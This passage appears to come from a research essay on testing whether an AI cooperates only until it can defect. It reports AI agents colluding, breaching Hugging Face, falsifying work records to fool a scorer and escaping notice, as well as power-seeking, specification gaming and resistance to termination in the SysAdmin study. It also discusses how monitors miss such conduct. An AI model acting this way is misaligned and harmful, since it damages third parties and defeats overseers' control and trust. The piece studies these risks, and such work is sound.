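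A stumble can happen in two ways. An AI that hasn't yet learned that people object to its aims may reveal them without choosing to defect, so its action threshold doesn't affect the timing. An AI that knows people object may defect because it overestimates its ability to hide or to win. The findings on overconfidence make this second kind of stumble more plausible, even for systems that have got past the first. But people learn from a stumble only if they notice it. Baum and colleagues point out that a deceiver's success depends on how hard people try to catch it as well as on its skill, so even an unskilled deceiver can succeed if nobody is trying hard.

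### How many thresholds this adds

An AI's action threshold depends on its aim and its rivals, because these affect how much it values success and waiting. The real chance of success at which it acts also depends on how accurately it estimates its own odds. The table below covers the three earlier cases, and its last column assumes the AI overestimates its odds twelvefold.

| Situation | Action threshold | Real chance when it acts, if its estimate is accurate | Real chance when it acts, if it is overconfident |
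|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is half as good as success | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| The same, but failure is much worse | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| Cooperation offers almost nothing | 5% | 5% | 0.4% |

Systems with identical abilities could therefore make their first attempt at a real chance of success anywhere from 0.4% to 75%. For a single ability on the logistic scale, that range covers 6.5 units, about 1.5 times the width of the whole onset. Each combination of aim, rivals and self-estimate has its own action threshold, and a system can move from one threshold to another without becoming more capable. It could do so, for example, on learning that a competitor has released a stronger model or that its own developer plans to retrain it.

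## Testing the hypothesis that an AI cooperates until it is able to defect

Suppose an overseer has watched a system behave well for a year. The system may be aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, or it may be cooperating only until it is able to defect. If it hasn't yet been able to defect, both hypotheses predict the same good behaviour. She wants to know whether she can tell them apart without seeing a defection.

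### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general problem famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because t hasn't arrived, also grue. These emeralds therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims disagree about emeralds not examined before t, which the second claim implies are blue.

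Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so this is no reason to reject "grue". A thing is "bleen" if somebody examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green", so "green" would look artificial to them. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a long record in successful predictions, which "green" has and "grue" doesn't.

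"Aligned" and "cooperative until able to defect" also fit the same evidence until the system is able to defect. Goodman's solution is less helpful here because neither description has much of a record of use in predictions about AI systems, and both fit people we know, such as an honest cashier and one who will steal once the manager leaves. We also have no reason to expect unexamined emeralds to be blue, whereas a system with bad aims has an obvious reason to change its behaviour once it can defect (the treacherous turn).

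But the parallel works only if there is a definite switch point. Goodman stipulates the time t, so anyone can check whether it has passed. Someone who says that an AI will cooperate "until it is able to defect", without specifying what that means, can explain away any amount of cooperation. If the AI passes up a chance to escape, they can say that it couldn't have stayed hidden, or that it couldn't have won even if it had.

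### Plurality, vagueness and incomparability

The switch point can fail to be definite because of plurality, vagueness or incomparability, and each needs a different remedy.

Plurality means there are several sharp points. In the running example, the system can first run a copy for an hour at time 2, and can first keep a copy hidden for a year at time 9. Both times are exact, so we only have to say which outcome we mean.

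A term is vague when it has borderline cases on a single scale. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair isn't, but no particular number of hairs separates the two. Similarly, a system that would succeed in 70% of its attempts at some outcome is neither clearly able nor clearly unable to achieve it. An overseer can remove the vagueness by choosing a required success rate, though she would find it hard to justify choosing 70% over 71%.

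Two profiles are incomparable when neither ranks above the other and they aren't tied, as with the earlier pair of systems that were each ahead on a different ability. Raising one system's better score would break a tie, but it wouldn't put that system ahead of the other. More precise scores wouldn't produce a ranking either. If an overseer argues that stronger systems than hers have had the chance to defect and haven't taken it, those systems' profiles must be comparable with her system's. Otherwise they weren't stronger in any sense that supports her argument, and she has to compare the systems route by route.

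Philosophers use a method called supervaluation to reason with an imprecise term. They consider every acceptable precise reading of the term. A statement is settled if it is true on all of these readings or false on all of them, and unsettled otherwise. Suppose "able to defect" has five acceptable readings, one for each outcome tabulated earlier, from running a copy for an hour to gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

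| System | Scores for exfiltration, concealment, persuasion and resource acquisition | "It is able to defect" | Prediction if its aims are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly weak | 1, 1, 1, 1 | False on every reading | It cooperates |
| In between | 9, 4, 8, 7 | True for a copy that runs for an hour or a month, false for the other three outcomes | Unsettled |
| Clearly dominant | 10, 10, 10, 10 | True on every reading | It defects |

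Supervaluation has an odd consequence when a system improves from clearly weak to clearly dominant. On each reading, the system becomes able to defect at an exact moment, so it is settled that there is such a moment. Yet if the moment differs between readings, no particular one is settled as the right one. Critics of supervaluation dislike this, but it explains how two people can agree that an AI must become able to defect at some point and then disagree about every point anyone proposes.

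### A version for each outcome

For systems in between, the hypothesis needs a separate version for each outcome. One version is that the AI will defect as soon as it can escape, and another is that it will wait until it can win outright. These versions make different predictions, so a single observation can be evidence against one without being evidence against the other.

Suppose an overseer starts with a probability of 0.6 that her system is aligned and 0.2 for each of these two versions. The system is able to escape, gets a chance that it believes is real, and declines it. An aligned system would certainly decline, and so would one waiting to win outright. A system that defects when able to escape would decline only 10% of the time, perhaps because it overlooked the chance. To update her probabilities, the overseer multiplies each one by the chance that such a system would decline, then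 divides each product by their sum, 0.82.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of declining | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Defects when able to escape | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Defects only when able to win outright | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The probability of the escape version is now close to zero. "Aligned" is still three times as probable as the patient version, as it was before the test, so the probability that the system is aligned cannot rise above 0.75, however many more chances to escape it declines.

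A tester learns nothing about the system's aims if the system thinks its chance of defecting successfully is below the threshold at which it would act, because it will then decline to defect whatever those aims are.

An overseer could also test versions of the hypothesis in between, such as one in which the AI cooperates until it can stay hidden for a year. The tests become more dangerous as the outcomes get worse, and if an AI is able to take over, only the takeover itself would prove that it wasn't aligned. Having several thresholds therefore makes part of the hypothesis testable, but not the version in which the AI waits until it can take over.

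### The Hugging Face intrusion

The versions that predict early defection also make predictions about existing systems. The best-documented case for checking these predictions occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent, a model working by itself with a set of tools, had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research carried out the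 investigation.

The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gathered resources, including other people's login credentials and the use of an outside computer. They did some of this by pooling their abilities, and METR thinks the group reached goals that a single agent of similar skill probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time.

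The agents' motive was to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code they had got by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes.

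METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
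| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work, though METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI considers the search for solutions a more important motive than METR does. This disagreement hardly affects the question of whether the agents defected, because on either account they mostly wanted to pass the test.

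The attack was arguably defection. Many agents recognised that it was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack, so "We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others, though nobody had given them that aim.

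However, OpenAI had given the agents the aim of passing the test, even though it hadn't authorised the means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Most of what happened seems better described as overzealous pursuit of a task than as defection. The help that agents gave one another at their own expense comes closest to defection.

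Neither version of the hypothesis fits this behaviour well. An AI that wanted to be free would have had better things to do with internet access than study a scorer. An AI waiting until it could win outright would have had good reason not to show hundreds of times that it could break into companies. But METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which an overseer would most want to know.

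The Alignment Forum entry on the treacherous turn warns against confusing it with a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities carry over to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. The intrusion looks more like a small sharp left turn. OpenAI found that, in at least one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during training, and that training sometimes rewarded them. It also says that the improvised message board put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Both hypotheses predict that an AI will behave well up to some point, but in a sharp left turn that point comes when the situation is new enough, however weak the AI is.

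### How much concealment the agents needed

Concealment was the agents' least developed ability. They found ways to falsify the record of their work, and METR found signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious trials, though it may have missed subtler ones. The agents don't seem to have managed to alter earlier entries during the period METR studied. Nearly all this effort went into fooling the automated scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. One of the clearest examples was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code that an agent submitted with an innocent-looking description.

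The agents needed little concealment to evade OpenAI. They had reached the internet by 8 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off their access. An alarm on 27 June had already led staff to discover agents using the message system in an earlier run of the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An overseer who estimates how much concealment an AI needs from what her monitoring could detect will therefore overestimate it if nobody acts on the alerts.

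METR's conclusions about deception are less reliable than its message counts. The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An internal OpenAI model did most of the rest, and the investigators couldn't run it to see how it behaved in other situations.

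### Two other cases

In 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all of them in 10 runs. If the actions had been spread randomly, they would have affected about 18 runs. This suggests that a system is more likely to overstep again in the same run once it has done so, so an overseer might get a lot of protection from stopping a run at the first unsanctioned action.

In one case, an AI submitted malicious code to a software project, but the maintainer refused to accept it. The AI had enough technical skill to write the code, but it wasn't good enough at persuasion, or at making harmful code look harmless, to get it accepted. "Unsanctioned" means only that nobody had authorised the action. Whether it was defection depends on why the AI did it. An agent that attacks a project because that seems the quickest way to finish its task is closer to the Hugging Face agents than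 to Bostrom's AI.

The other case took place outside a test. In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Access to a portal is far from control of the system behind it, and it doesn't show that the agents wanted anything beyond their task. The delay is more informative because it shows that an intrusion can go unnoticed for about two months, whether or not the AI tries to hide it. An AI that defects when able to escape might therefore have its chance earlier than a test of its concealment would suggest.

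### Power-seeking in ordinary work

Incidents don't show how often AI systems behave like this, because they attract attention only when something goes wrong. In the July 2026 study *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar measured the rate in routine work. They put seven models in charge of a computer in an isolated environment and looked for power-seeking, which they defined as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. For example, a model asked to create an account with read-only access might also give itself full administrator rights.

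Azarm and colleagues tested models under four conditions: a threat of termination if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. An AI judge flagged 51 of them (1.82%) as power-seeking. People checked the flagged cases and rejected 11, leaving 40.

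The table gives each model's rate of power-seeking, corrected for the judge's errors. It also gives average scores for resistance to an order to abandon the task and for specification gaming, which means meeting the literal requirements of a test without doing the job.

| Model | Power-seeking | Specification gaming | Resistance to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 2.2% | 71.3% |
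| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 8.4% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 1.8% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The highest rate of power-seeking, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, is probably an overestimate. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and it sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of its score to this kind of hallucination.

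The resistance scores are less alarming than they look. The order arrived mid-run with the correct security code, but Claude Opus 4.6 usually took it for a trick because it came in a user message instead of through the channel for system instructions, which the researchers could not use once a conversation had begun. Suspicion of impostors is useful in an AI that looks after a computer, but an overseer who urgently needed to stop this one would still have had trouble doing so.

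Claude also tried to avoid termination, but did so openly. It went back to repair tasks it had failed and said it was doing so to get its pass rate above 70%. Across all seven models, the judge flagged power-seeking in 7 of 700 tasks under the threat of termination alone and in 14 of 700 with neither the threat nor the warning. The threat didn't increase power-seeking overall, and the difference could easily be chance.

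To check that they could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the method catches open power-seeking, but it is weaker evidence that the method catches hidden power-seeking, because the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro and people reviewed only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had passed.

The study's most useful finding for this question is that the judge flagged harder tasks more often. It flagged 8.7% of tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Hallucination may explain part of the difference. Grok 4 Fast was flagged least often, largely because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. OpenAI similarly found that agents were more likely to join the message board and the Hugging Face attack when their tasks were harder and they reasoned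 for longer.

An AI waiting for a good opportunity should misbehave more when it is more likely to get away with it, whereas an overzealous AI should misbehave more when honest methods fail. Both sets of findings fit the overzealous AI better. The warning about reviewers is also some evidence. An AI that cared about getting caught should have behaved better after it, but the judge flagged 15 of 700 tasks with the warning alone and 14 with neither warning nor threat. These numbers are too small to settle the matter. A better experiment would keep task difficulty the same and vary how closely people seemed to be watching.

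### What a patient system would show

A patient system, one that waits until it can win outright, would show none of this behavior. It would look after the computer honestly, ignore the message board and leave Hugging Face alone. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the intrusion "a major warning shot". It was one for people worried about overzealous agents, but a patient system would give no such warning.

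This objection is right about behaviour, but an AI that runs as many copies would find it harder to stay patient without being detected. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If each copy of a patient system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving itself away, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 copies did so. Someone would still have to notice that copy's behaviour and recognise what it meant.

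A patient AI may also have to plan, and its written reasoning may reveal those plans even when its actions don't. The transcripts METR studied include the agents' raw reasoning, in which they wrote frankly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read it. Suppose the overseer in the earlier example reads her system's reasoning and finds no sign of a plan to wait. If a patient system would leave such a sign half the time, and a system of any other kind never would, the probability that the system is aligned rises from 0.73 to 0.83. Declined escapes alone could never raise it above 0.75, however many there were. Goodman's problem has no equivalent of this evidence, because emeralds have no reasoning to read. But the evidence loses its value if the system can plan without writing anything down, or if it suspects that people are reading.

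A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it suspects a test half the time and always declines to escape when it does. A system that would defect when able to escape then declines 55% of the time instead of 10%, so seeing the system decline raises the probability of "aligned" only from 0.6 to 0.66. Azarm and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making their environment realistic and checking the models' stated thoughts for signs that they had recognised a test. That check wouldn't reveal a suspicion that a model didn't state.

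Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The Hugging Face agents knew they would be scored, which caused most of their misconduct. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software setup of its ordinary ChatGPT product. This is reassuring about ordinary use if the instructions made the models more careful, but less so if the models behaved better because they thought they were talking to a customer.

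Real incidents partly avoid this difficulty. The agents knew they were in a test, but the company they attacked was real, and some of them noted that the breach was real. Their use of the access they gained is therefore better evidence than a staged opportunity would provide about whether an AI defects when it is able to escape. But most of this evidence concerns one internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.
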